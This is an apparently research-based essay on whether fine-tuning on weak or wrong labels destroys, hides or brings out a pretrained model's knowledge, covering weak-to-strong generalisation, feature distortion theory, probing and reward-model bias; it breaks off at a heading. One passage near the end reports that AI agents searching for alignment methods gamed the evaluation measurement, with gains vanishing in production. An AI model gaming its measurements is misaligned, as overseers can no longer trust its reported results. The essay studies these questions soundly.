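# Does fine-tuning on imperfect oversight labels destroy what the base model already knew?

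## What the base model knows and what the labels teach

Developers turn a pretrained AI model into an assistant, a classifier or a judge by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples labelled with the behaviour they want. The labels come from people or other models, and some are wrong. A large model may know more about a task than whoever labels its training data, and then a wrong label pushes it towards a worse answer than it could have given. Researchers disagree about whether such training destroys the model's better knowledge, hides it, replaces it with an imitation of the labeller, or brings it out.

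Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers run a network over a large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). A *base model* is the model at the end of that stage. It holds a great deal of knowledge but has little tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush and then ran on into senators, an executive order and stray facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the name, and their answers differed mostly in form. Much of the optimism about fine-tuning rests on the hope that this is the usual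 case.

Instruction fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining (the number that training reduces) but different data. Lambert puts its usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, at one to two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. Some experiments start from a model that has already gone through this stage. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, for example, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train students that start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Labels had therefore already influenced what such a model knew before the experiment began.

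Each layer of the network turns every token into a vector of numbers, thousands long in a large model. These vectors are the model's *features*, or representations. The *output layer* is a linear map from the final vector to next-token probabilities or, in a judge, to a score. Behaviour can change because the features changed or because the output layer weighs the same features differently. A *linear probe* helps to tell these cases apart. A researcher freezes the model, records its features for a set of inputs, and trains a linear classifier on them. If the classifier can separate true statements from false ones on new inputs, the features carry that distinction, whatever the model outputs.

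Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-16 addition to it (the rank Le and colleagues use) has about 131,000 trainable numbers.

Researchers often measure how far a model has moved by computing the *KL divergence* between its output probabilities and the original model's. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. If P splits 60 to 40 between two answers, KL(P‖Q) with natural logarithms is 0.02 when Q is an even split and 0.31 when Q splits 90 to 10. Penalizing this divergence is one form of *anchoring*, which here means any method that holds a fine-tuned model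 near its starting point in weights, features or outputs.

### From preferences to a soft label

Much of the labelling used to train assistants consists of comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which is easier than writing a good response. Lambert notes that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. A *reward model* is trained on these choices to give any single response a score r, with preferred responses scoring higher. It is usually a language model with a small linear head that computes the score from the final feature vector.

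The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength s and sets the probability that a judge prefers a to b at s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). Write each strength as e to the power of a score r, divide top and bottom by the strength of a, and the expression becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)).

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and adding ten to every score changes nothing. For plain human choices, training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

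A labeller that is itself a reward model can supply a probability instead of a bare choice. This is a *soft label*. Suppose a supervisor scores response a 0.4 higher than response b. The sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60, so the target q is 0.60. The student being trained gives its own probability p that a is better, and its loss on this pair, the cross-entropy, is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. The loss is 0.673, its minimum, at p = 0.60 and 0.984 at p = 0.90. The difference, 0.311, is the KL divergence between the 60–40 and 90–10 splits above. In general, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the labels to the student plus a constant fixed by the labels.

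Now suppose that b is the better response, and that the student's features make this clear. A student that used those features and put only 0.20 on a would have a loss of 1.055, more than 50% higher than that of a student that copied the supervisor. This is because the formula doesn't include which response is actually better. A student that fits the labels perfectly therefore reproduces the supervisor's errors too.

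Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation, but real training stops short of that because developers train on limited data for a small number of passes. The student's behavior on new inputs then depends on what it learns most readily from the labels it saw, which could be the task or the supervisor's habits.

### The weak-to-strong design

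Studying this with people as the weak party would require models that outperform people and a way to grade those models' answers. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, use a small model instead of people. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels and call it the *weak supervisor*. Its predictions on new examples are the *weak labels*. A larger model fine-tuned on the weak labels is the *strong student*, and the same larger model fine-tuned on correct labels is the *strong ceiling*. Correct labels are available throughout, but the student never trains on them.

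The result is a single figure, the *performance gap recovered* or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If, for example, the supervisor's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor, 1 when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found values above 0 in nearly all their settings, using base models from the GPT-4 family.

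PGR is a ratio, so it can become extreme when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. Le and colleagues report one PGR of 1,537.5 percent, which means that the student's gain over the supervisor was about fifteen times the ceiling's. PGR also doesn't show why a student falls short of the ceiling. The student at 72 percent may have lost knowledge that would have taken it to 80, or it may have kept the knowledge and followed the supervisor anyway. Even a PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student copied the supervisor, because two models can be right equally often on different questions, so Burns and colleagues also count how often student and supervisor give the same answer. They describe the ceiling as intuitively "everything the strong model knows", but it is only a proxy for that knowledge because it also comes from fine-tuning.

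The practical worry behind the design is that people will not be able to check a future model's work, such as a program a million lines long. They would want that model's *alignment-relevant knowledge*, meaning what it represents about which outputs are true, wanted or harmful. This knowledge is separate from the model's disposition to act on it, since a model could represent that a piece of code contains a back door and still write the code.

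### Random and systematic errors

A labeller who knows the right answer but clicks the wrong button makes a random error. Suppose such slips flip 20 percent of the labels on some type of question. The prediction that best fits these labels gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, so a student that always picks the more likely answer is right every time. More data makes this result more reliable.

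A labeller who prefers long answers causes a different problem, *systematic error*, which follows a pattern the student can learn. Suppose this labeller picks the wrong response 70 percent of the time when it is the longer one. The student then fits the labels best by assigning the wrong response a probability of 0.7 in those cases, and training on more of these labels only reinforces the mistake.

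The accuracy of a set of labels is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy, either at random or on the longest prompts. Students trained on these equally accurate sets generalised very differently. Performance often improved throughout training when the flips were random, but students soon began to fit the errors when the flips were on the longest prompts.

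*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence from several preference datasets that annotators tend to pick the longer response, so a reward model trained on their labels can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Cheems* (2025), on Chinese reward models, reports that both human and GPT annotators leaned towards longer responses when the difference in length was moderate, but that people preferred the shorter one when the difference became too large. None of these preferences was very strong. Longer answers are also often better, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for correctness and counts a reward model as length-biased if verbosity alone can make it prefer an incorrect response. By that measure, some current reward models have overcorrected and penalise length.

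Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while data from AI labellers have low noise and high bias. The findings on length suggest that the bias in human data is low only by comparison. Still, if the rule is roughly right, errors in weak labels from a model tend to be biases, which do not average out.

Fine-tuning can also do damage through narrow training data or changes to the model's features, not only through wrong labels. A reward model trained on correctly labelled customer-service chats may do well on more chats from the same source (*in-distribution*) but badly on medical questions (*out-of-distribution*). Training also changes the model's features, which can disrupt its behaviour on inputs very different from the training data. If label errors, data coverage and feature changes all vary in the same experiment, we can't tell which caused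 the damage.

### Three tests of whether a model still knows something

When a fine-tuned model gives wrong answers where the base model gave right ones, training may have erased the knowledge or only hidden it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show which happened. Researchers can use three tests to investigate, but the tests can give conflicting results.

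The obvious test is the output test, in which researchers ask the model a question and mark its answer. The results vary with the question's wording and with random sampling, so careful versions pool results from many paraphrases or many attempts.

The probe test looks for the knowledge in the model's features. Studies of this type consistently find what *LUMOS* (2026) describes as an "expression gap", information inside the model that does not reach its outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap. For each factual question, it defines knowledge as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. It scores the answers once by the model's output probabilities and once with a linear probe on its hidden states. Over about 1,700 questions and three instruction-tuned models, the probe scores showed 40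 percent more knowledge on average than the output probabilities, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Because these models had already been fine-tuned, the same measurements on their base models would be needed to learn whether fine-tuning opened the gap.

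The third test is to fine-tune the model briefly on a few correct examples and check whether performance returns on other items. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a study of attempts to remove knowledge on purpose, uses this as its main check. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a model that had learned the biographies of invented people. When the model was trained on new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent, and a model from the end of the new training still recovered to 96 percent. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model must have retained the facts.

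A made-up example shows how a model can fail the output test and pass the other two. A reward model has just two features for each response: correctness, which is 1 or 0, and length, on the same scale. At first its score is the correctness feature alone. Fine-tuning on labels from the labeller who prefers long answers changes the score to 0.2 times correctness plus 1 times length. A short correct response now scores 0.2 and a long wrong one scores 1.0, so the model gives the wrong response a 0.69 probability of being better and fails the output test. A probe on the two features still separates correct from incorrect responses perfectly, because the correctness feature has not changed. Brief retraining on properly labelled pairs about other questions raises the weight on correctness again. The model has *hidden knowledge*, which no longer shows in its outputs but takes little effort to read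 or restore. If fine-tuning had set the correctness feature to 0 for every response, the model would have failed all three tests.

Something like this split occurs in real networks. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), by Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, measures forgetting at the output layer and with a probe on frozen features. In pretrained models, the features lost almost nothing, even when the researchers mixed very little old data into the new training.

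Probing and brief retraining can each mislead. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a probe trained on many correct labels may partly learn the task from them. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. On a group of language tasks, Burns and colleagues' probes on base models averaged 72 percent with correct labels, while full fine-tuning on the same labels reached 82 percent, so a linear classifier missed some of what the models could do. Brief retraining might teach the knowledge again rather than recover it. Zheng and colleagues could rule this out for isolated facts, but it is harder to rule out for a skill such as spotting a bad argument, because practice on one argument helps with the next. For a skill, the fair comparison is with a similar model that never had it and gets the same short training.

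### Four views

The distortion view is that fine-tuning changes the features for inputs like the training data but not for others, which damages good knowledge even where the labels are correct. The elicitation view is that a strong model already has the concept it needs, and flawed labels are enough to elicit it. The imitation view is that the student will learn the labeller's mistakes along with the task, especially when the mistakes follow a simple pattern. The hidden-knowledge view is that most knowledge that seems lost is still in the model but harder to access, and a probe or a little retraining can reveal it. More than one of these views can be true of the same model. The made-up reward model above, for example, imitates its labeller's preference for length, but its knowledge of correctness is intact.

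## The view that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

The distortion view rests on a result about correct labels. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe as ways of fitting a pretrained model to a new task. Here the probe is used as a finished model and not only as a test. Researchers already knew that full fine-tuning usually performs better on in-distribution data, because it can adapt the features to the task. The paper showed that it can perform worse than the probe on out-of-distribution data, although both learn from the same examples.

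They call the cause *feature distortion*: after fine-tuning, one output layer no longer suits both the features that changed and those that did not.

### A network with two linear layers

The proof concerns a very simple network. An input x is a list of d numbers, and a matrix B turns it into k features. The output layer v has k weights, which combine the features into one prediction, v·Bx. Kumar and colleagues suggest thinking of d as about 10,000 and k as about 100. B comes from pretraining, but the output layer is new, so it starts at zero or at random values.

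Training reduces the squared difference between the label y and the prediction. Write e for the error that remains on an example, y − v·Bx. A small step of gradient descent then changes the two layers in proportion to

change in B = e v xᵀ

change in v = e Bx.

The step changes the features of any other input u by the change in B times u, which is e v (x·u). If u is at right angles to x, then x·u is zero and the features of u do not change. Likewise, an input at right angles to every training example keeps its pretrained features throughout training. This holds for wrong labels as well as right ones, because the label enters these formulas only through e.

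The model's output for u can still change, because every input shares the output layer v. Training fits v to the new features of the training inputs, and the model then applies it to the old features of u.

The changes to the two layers also share the factor e, so the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during training if the steps are very small. The output layer therefore cannot grow from zero while the features stay fixed.

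### A worked example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the network has one feature. The true rule is to add the two numbers, so the correct weights are (1, 1). The pretrained feature is perfect, with B = (1, 1). The output weight v starts at 0, and the only training input is (1, 0), with its correct label, 1.

A probe keeps B fixed and raises v until the prediction is 1, which happens at v = 1. The model now computes (1, 1). It is correct on the input (0, 1), although it has never trained on any similar input.

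Full fine-tuning changes both v and b1, the first entry of B. The second entry stays at 1 because the training input has a zero in that position. Training keeps v² − b1² at its starting value of −1 and ends when v times b1 equals 1. Squaring that condition and substituting b1² = v² + 1 gives v⁴ + v² = 1, so v = 0.786 and b1 = 1.272. The product vB is then (1, 0.786), and the model's output is correct on the training input but 21 percent too low on (0, 1).

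Stopping earlier would not help, because the model's answer for (0, 1) is v, which rises from 0 to 0.786 and never reaches 1.

Fine-tuning has not changed the feature for (0, 1), and an output weight of 1 would turn it into the right answer. But the training input now needs a weight of 0.786, and the model has only one output weight. In this model, distortion leaves features outside the training data intact, but they now need a different output weight from the features that fine-tuning changed. Refitting the output weight on (0, 1) would restore the right answer for that input.

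If the label is wrong, 0.5 instead of 1, the probe ends at v = 0.5 and computes (0.5, 0.5). Fine-tuning ends at v = 0.455 and b1 = 1.099, and computes (0.5, 0.455). On (0, 1), where the truth is 1, the probe is off by 0.5 and the fine-tuned model by 0.545, so nearly all of the fine-tuned model's error comes from the label. The probed model is wrong everywhere even though its features are still perfect.

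They do make the repair easier. If someone later supplies the correct label for (1, 0) and retrains only the output weight, the probed model returns to (1, 1), while the fine-tuned model reaches (1, 0.910).

### The theorem and its conditions

For the general case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning, and it holds at every moment of training:

√error ≥ √σ × [ (c / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

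Here w is the true rule, and σ measures how strongly the test inputs are present in the direction they cover least. The number c, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the pretrained features respond to directions missing from the training data, and ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. φ measures how poor the initial output layer is, where φ² = |(v₀·v′)² − (v′·v′)²|, v₀ is the initial output layer and v′ is the ideal one.

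In the proof, inputs outside the training data keep their old features, so the output layer must end close to v′ for the model to be right about them. The output layer starts far from v′, so it has to change a lot to get there. Because the layers change together, the features of the training inputs must also change a lot, and v′ then no longer suits them, so the model ends up wrong about one group or the other.

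If the pretrained features are poor, ε is large and the bracket turns negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Fine-tuning may even help. If pretraining had produced B = (1, 1.3) in the example above, the probe would compute (1, 1.3) and fine-tuning (1, 1.022), because the distortion would cancel most of the pretraining error. Kumar and colleagues consider such a cancellation unlikely in general but could not rule it out, which is why ε enters their formula with a minus sign.

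The shift must also be large, with test inputs extending far in directions the training data lack. On the input (1, 0.1), the first fine-tuned model above outputs 1.079 instead of the correct 1.1, an error of 2 percent. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning can outperform a probe when the pretrained features are flawed, because it can correct them, while a probe generally cannot fit the task exactly.

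If the output layer starts at v′, φ is zero and the lower limit disappears. A possible remedy is therefore to train a probe first and then fine-tune all the weights. In the example, the probe ends with e = 0, and every later update contains e as a factor, so the weights do not change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this sequence has no out-of-distribution error when the features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features. With the wrong label, the probe reaches e = 0 at v = 0.5, and the model likewise stays at (0.5, 0.5).

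### Ten shifts in image recognition

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested image classifiers on ten shifts between training and test data. They trained one model on drawings and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. They trained another on black bears and sloth bears, among other animals, and tested it on brown bears and polar bears. A third learned to classify satellite images of North America and was tested on images of Africa and Europe.

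Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent in-distribution, and the probe averaged 82.9 percent. The probe did better out-of-distribution, with 66.2 percent compared to 59.3 percent for fine-tuning. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat both, at 85.7 percent in-distribution and 68.9 percent out-of-distribution.

The probe's lead averaged seven points but varied widely across the ten shifts. It won on eight of them, and three of those (the drawings and two difficult variants of the ImageNet photo collection) account for about 60 of the 69 points in the total gap. On most of the others it led by 2 to 6 points. It lost on the two test sets that other researchers had built to replicate the training data as closely as possible, by almost 10 points on one. This pattern fits the condition that the shift must be large. The condition that the pretrained features must be good also held up. When the team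 switched to a weaker pretrained model on the animal images, full fine-tuning won out-of-distribution by 71 percent to 66.

Early stopping does not fix distortion in practice either, though it would if the problem were ordinary overfitting. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to choose each method's stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning rose only to 61.3 percent, while the probe rose to 67.1 percent.

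Their measurements of the features are less decisive. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but under the linear model, out-of-distribution features should not move at all where they share no direction with the training data, and here they moved 89 percent as far. It is unclear whether so small a difference can explain the loss of accuracy. Probing before fine-tuning cut the movement in both groups to about a twentieth.

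All of these classifiers learned from the benchmarks' own labels, not from a weaker model's guesses. The experiments therefore isolate the effects of narrow training data and feature movement, and better labels would not have prevented the observed losses. The experiments don't measure how much weak labels would add to those losses.

### Probing before fine-tuning in language models

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the theory to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, which treats a network as linear in its weights near its starting point. For any two inputs, the kernel describes how a training step on one changes the output for the other.

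In this approximation, the change in an input's features is a sum over training examples. Each term contains the initial output layer V once, multiplied by δ, the gap between the label and the model's predicted probability. The resulting change in the output contains V twice, so with a larger output layer, the same change in output requires less feature movement. Probing makes the output layer much larger. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, its norm rose from about 1 to 120. Features therefore move less after a probe both because the errors δ are smaller and because the output layer is larger. Tomihari and Sato also used a learning rate ten times lower for the second stage on these reviews, which must account for some of the difference.

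The large output layer makes the model overconfident. Tomihari and Sato mostly corrected this afterwards by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant.

Their labels were correct, but the formula also applies to weak labels. Suppose a probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. If the label is correct, δ is 0.05, and if the label is wrong, δ is 0.95. So a wrong label that the probe has not already fit pulls on the features nineteen times as hard as a correct one. Training the probe first on weak labels would make the features move less overall during later fine-tuning, but label errors would cause a larger share of that movement.

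The language model in these experiments was RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019. The researchers trained it to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other collections of text. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average distance that the features of Amazon reviews moved.

| Method | Feature movement | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
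| Probe only | 0 | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 2.3 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Probe, then LoRA | 2.2 | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

The image result does not carry over straightforwardly. Probing alone is less accurate than full fine-tuning on all three out-of-distribution sets, by almost 16 points on SST-5, and by more than 5 points in-distribution. The in-distribution gap suggests that RoBERTa's frozen features were not good enough for this task and that the theorem's main condition failed. Probing before fine-tuning reduced feature movement by almost 90%, but it changed out-of-distribution accuracy by about a point at most, with standard deviations of one to three points. LoRA did best on two of the three out-of-distribution sets, although it moved the features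 five times as far as probing and then fine-tuning did. This ordering suggests that feature movement is not the main cause of the losses in accuracy.

Full fine-tuning also moved the features of the other three collections 87 to 95 percent as far as those of the Amazon reviews, similar to what happened with the animal images.

Later theory gives some idea of when features stay nearly fixed. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested 14 tasks and found that fine-tuning often follows the kernel approximation when the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. The model can then use its existing output layer, so there is no random layer to fit. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that several earlier studies never measured how closely ordinary fine-tuning follows the approximation.

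Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, prove that a wide enough transformer, stopped at the right time, approaches its target with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. This is compatible with the finding that early stopping doesn't cure distortion, because their error is an average over the fine-tuning distribution, where distortion does little harm. Their target is the average label for each input, so random label errors cancel out but systematic ones remain, and a model that learns the labeller's bias counts as a success in their theory.

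A more recent experiment compares the benefit of preserving features with that of starting from better ones. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses Pythia, a family of small base models with ten public pretraining runs that differ only in random seed. Fine-tuning taught the models facts about invented people, cities and countries. The test questions joined two such facts, about people for whom the model had learned each fact but had never had to combine them. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones, depending only on the seed.

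The researchers then took the worst of the smaller models, which scored 0.222. Keeping its features near their starting point raised the score to between 0.244 and 0.291, depending on the layer. At layer 10, this method gave 0.256, while training the model to match the features of a better seed gave 0.403. The labels were again correct. Preserving features therefore helped a little in a real language model, even one with comparatively poor features, but the quality of the features mattered much more.

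### New output layers and LoRA in reward models

Reward models seem to fit the theorem's case, because the linear head that computes the score is new and usually starts with random weights, so the initial error φ is likely to be large.

The linear argument also applies to training on comparisons. In a linear network, the gap between the scores of responses a and b is v·B(a − b). The training input is in effect a − b, so training doesn't change the features in any direction in which paired responses never differ. If every pair contrasts a helpful answer with an equally honest but unhelpful one, training changes the output layer but not the features along the direction of honesty. The training data can therefore be narrow with respect to honesty even if it is full of honest text.

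Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* while developing a feature penalty. They started from instruction-tuned models, not base models, and compared reward models with frozen and trainable features. With 8,000 training comparisons, the frozen model scored 68.8 percent on HHH-Alignment, an out-of-distribution set of judgments about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the fine-tuned model scored 65.1 percent. This is the reversal the theory predicts. On a second out-of-distribution set, of human judgments on chatbot answers, the two models scored almost the same, at 67.6 and 67.7 percent.

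More data removed the effect. With 40,000 comparisons, the fine-tuned model scored 70.3 percent on HHH-Alignment and the frozen model 68.6. With 400,000, the scores were 73.4 and 66.4. The linear theory can accommodate this, because a larger and more varied training set leaves fewer directions uncovered. But some of the image classifiers showed distortion even after training on over a million examples, so size alone can't explain the difference. Another likely reason is that the frozen features were not sufficient for judging preferences. Even in-distribution, the frozen model stayed near 64 percent with 400,000 comparisons, while the fine-tuned model reached 72.

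For the two larger training sets, "fine-tuned" means trained with LoRA, which is common for reward models. LoRA can still distort the features even though it leaves the original matrices unchanged, because the model computes its features from the sum of the original matrix and LoRA's addition. Tomihari and Sato argue that LoRA behaves like full fine-tuning with the feature part of the kernel multiplied by a constant. If they are right, LoRA reduces the distortion without changing its pattern.

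Their proof covers the linear model and guarantees the approximation with a probability of at least 1 − 4 exp(−(t² − t³)r/4), where r is the rank of the addition and t is the permitted error. Since t² − t³ is at most 4/27, this bound is negative for every rank below 38, so the proof guarantees nothing at those ranks. Tomihari and Sato used rank 8, and Yang and colleagues used rank 32. A measurement on RoBERTa is better evidence, because it found that the feature parts of the two kernels had a similar shape.

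The distances that features moved are less consistent with a uniform reduction. Under LoRA, the features of the three out-of-distribution collections moved 58 to 75 percent as far as those of the Amazon reviews, compared with 87 to 95 percent under full fine-tuning. LoRA's changes were therefore more uneven, although they were smaller. According to the distortion theory, unevenness causes errors, so LoRA's better accuracy on two of the three collections is evidence against unevenness as the main cause there.

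None of these studies used weak labels from a smaller model. Le and colleagues did, also with LoRA, and found that in-distribution gains did not reliably transfer to other preference data. This would happen if fine-tuning had distorted the pretrained features, but also if the student had learned its supervisor's mistakes on one kind of data and carried them over to another.

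## The view that weak labels bring out existing knowledge

Holders of the elicitation view expect weak labels to mostly help when the model already has the relevant concept. Burns and colleagues argue, for example, that a model that can write complicated programs should also represent whether a program does what the user asked. Its supervisor then doesn't need to teach it how to judge programs. The labels only need to indicate which of the model's many concepts the developers want, and labels that are often wrong may be good enough for that.

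A simple calculation makes this view plausible. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no concepts are easy to read from a model's features. One is the right concept, and the other 999 are unrelated to it. Each label has a 70 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others. The right concept will match about 70 percent of the labels, and each of the others will match about 50 percent. By a standard probability bound, 270 labels are enough for the right concept to be the best match with 99 percent probability.

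Real supervisors' errors follow patterns, however, so the list of concepts may also include what this supervisor would say. That concept matches every label, so it fits better than the correct concept however many labels there are. The elicitation view therefore holds only if the student picks up the truth more easily than the supervisor's habits.

Whether it is easier depends on the student's features. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a very crude supervisor that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and skips all others. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by putting large weights on those two words, but then it has no basis for classifying documents that contain neither. A linear classifier trained on the same labels, but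 using features from a pretrained sentence model, corrects some of the supervisor's mistakes and does reasonably well on the documents the supervisor skipped.

Their explanation is that a strong student often cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making others. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one review but correctly labels nine paraphrases of it, and the student gives all ten the same answer because their features are similar. The correct answer matches nine of the ten weak labels, so a student trained only to match those labels will still choose it. This correction fails if the supervisor also mislabels most of the paraphrases, as it might if its errors follow a pattern.

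### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

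Students did best on the language tasks, where they recovered more than 20 percent of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent. PGR rose with student size, as the elicitation view predicts if larger models have clearer concepts. In chess, PGR fell as the student grew. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. For reward models, PGR was usually around 10 percent and almost never exceeded 20.

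Reward modelling is the task closest to alignment, so its low PGR is a serious problem for the view. One possible explanation is that a base model has no prominent concept of what ChatGPT's labellers prefer. Burns and colleagues tested a remedy they call generative fine-tuning. Before using any weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of all the conversations in the comparison data, without marking which responses were preferred and which were rejected. PGR then rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. Since the student had seen no preference labels at this stage, the gain supports the idea that weak labels work better once the concept is prominent. The text may still have contained some information about preferences, because people or stronger models had written some of the responses.

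A more general objection is that the knowledge these tasks required may have been too easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that pretraining included questions similar to those in at least one of their science datasets. They also showed that, on seven language tasks, the largest models came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels when given just five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Future models may have knowledge that no person has written down, which could be harder to bring out.

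Burns and colleagues found one case where the pretraining data could not have contained the answers. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. These models still became much more accurate than AlexNet. But object categories may be unusually easy to find in images, so the result doesn't show that a model would find a concept such as honesty as easily.

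The prompting test also helps to distinguish lost knowledge from misdirected behaviour. Accuracy fell when the researchers put weak labels in the prompt instead of correct ones. Prompting changes no weights, so the weak labels could not have erased anything, and the model must have been following them. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels worked at least as well as fine-tuning on them. A student can therefore fall short of its ceiling by an amount similar to that seen after fine-tuning, without any damage to its features.

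Later methods have also usually left part of the gap open, according to *Trust Functions* (2026) and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an exception, in which a small chat model supervised the base model Qwen 3-4B. Two people spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then spent five more days searching for better methods and reached 0.97.

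This suggests that weak labels were enough to almost reach the ceiling on that data. But the agents could check their methods against an evaluation server, so correct labels guided the search even though the student never trained on them. Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to game the measurement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

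### A probe before and after weak labels

The most direct evidence on whether weak labels destroy knowledge is a probe experiment that Burns and colleagues ran on some of the language tasks. With correct labels, a probe on the base model averaged 72 percent and full fine-tuning averaged 82 percent. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on weak labels, then trained a second probe on its new features, again with correct labels. This probe averaged 78 percent, six points above the base model's probe and four below full fine-tuning.

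The second probe did better than the first, so the true concept had become easier to read even though the fine-tuning used only the weak model's answers. If weak labels had mainly damaged the features these tasks need, the second probe should have done worse.

The two-layer linear network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Each training step changes the features by e v xᵀ, where e is the label minus the prediction. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and suppose the supervisor flips 30 percent of labels at random. Early in training, predictions are near zero, so e is roughly equal to the label and averages 0.7y − 0.3y, or 0.4y. The average step therefore points in the same direction as it would with correct labels, but is 40 percent of the size. Systematic errors don't cancel out and can turn the step towards the supervisor's mistakes. The probe result suggests that, on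 these tasks, the useful part of the signal was larger than the part from systematic errors.

The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. The student's features had improved, but its answers did not fully reflect them. This supports both the hidden-knowledge view and the elicitation view.

The experiment does not rule out that weak labels made some knowledge easier to read while destroying other knowledge that a linear probe cannot detect. A better test would be to fully fine-tune the weakly trained model on correct labels and see whether it still reached 82 percent. Burns and colleagues do not report that test.

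They also did not compare the second probe with one on a model trained on the same text without labels. Generative fine-tuning had helped on reward modelling, so the text alone might account for some of the six points here. They left reward modelling out of the probe experiment, although PGR was lowest there. Each probe was tested on the task that the weak labels covered, whereas the distortion view predicts damage mainly on other inputs.

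### A reward made of separate tasks

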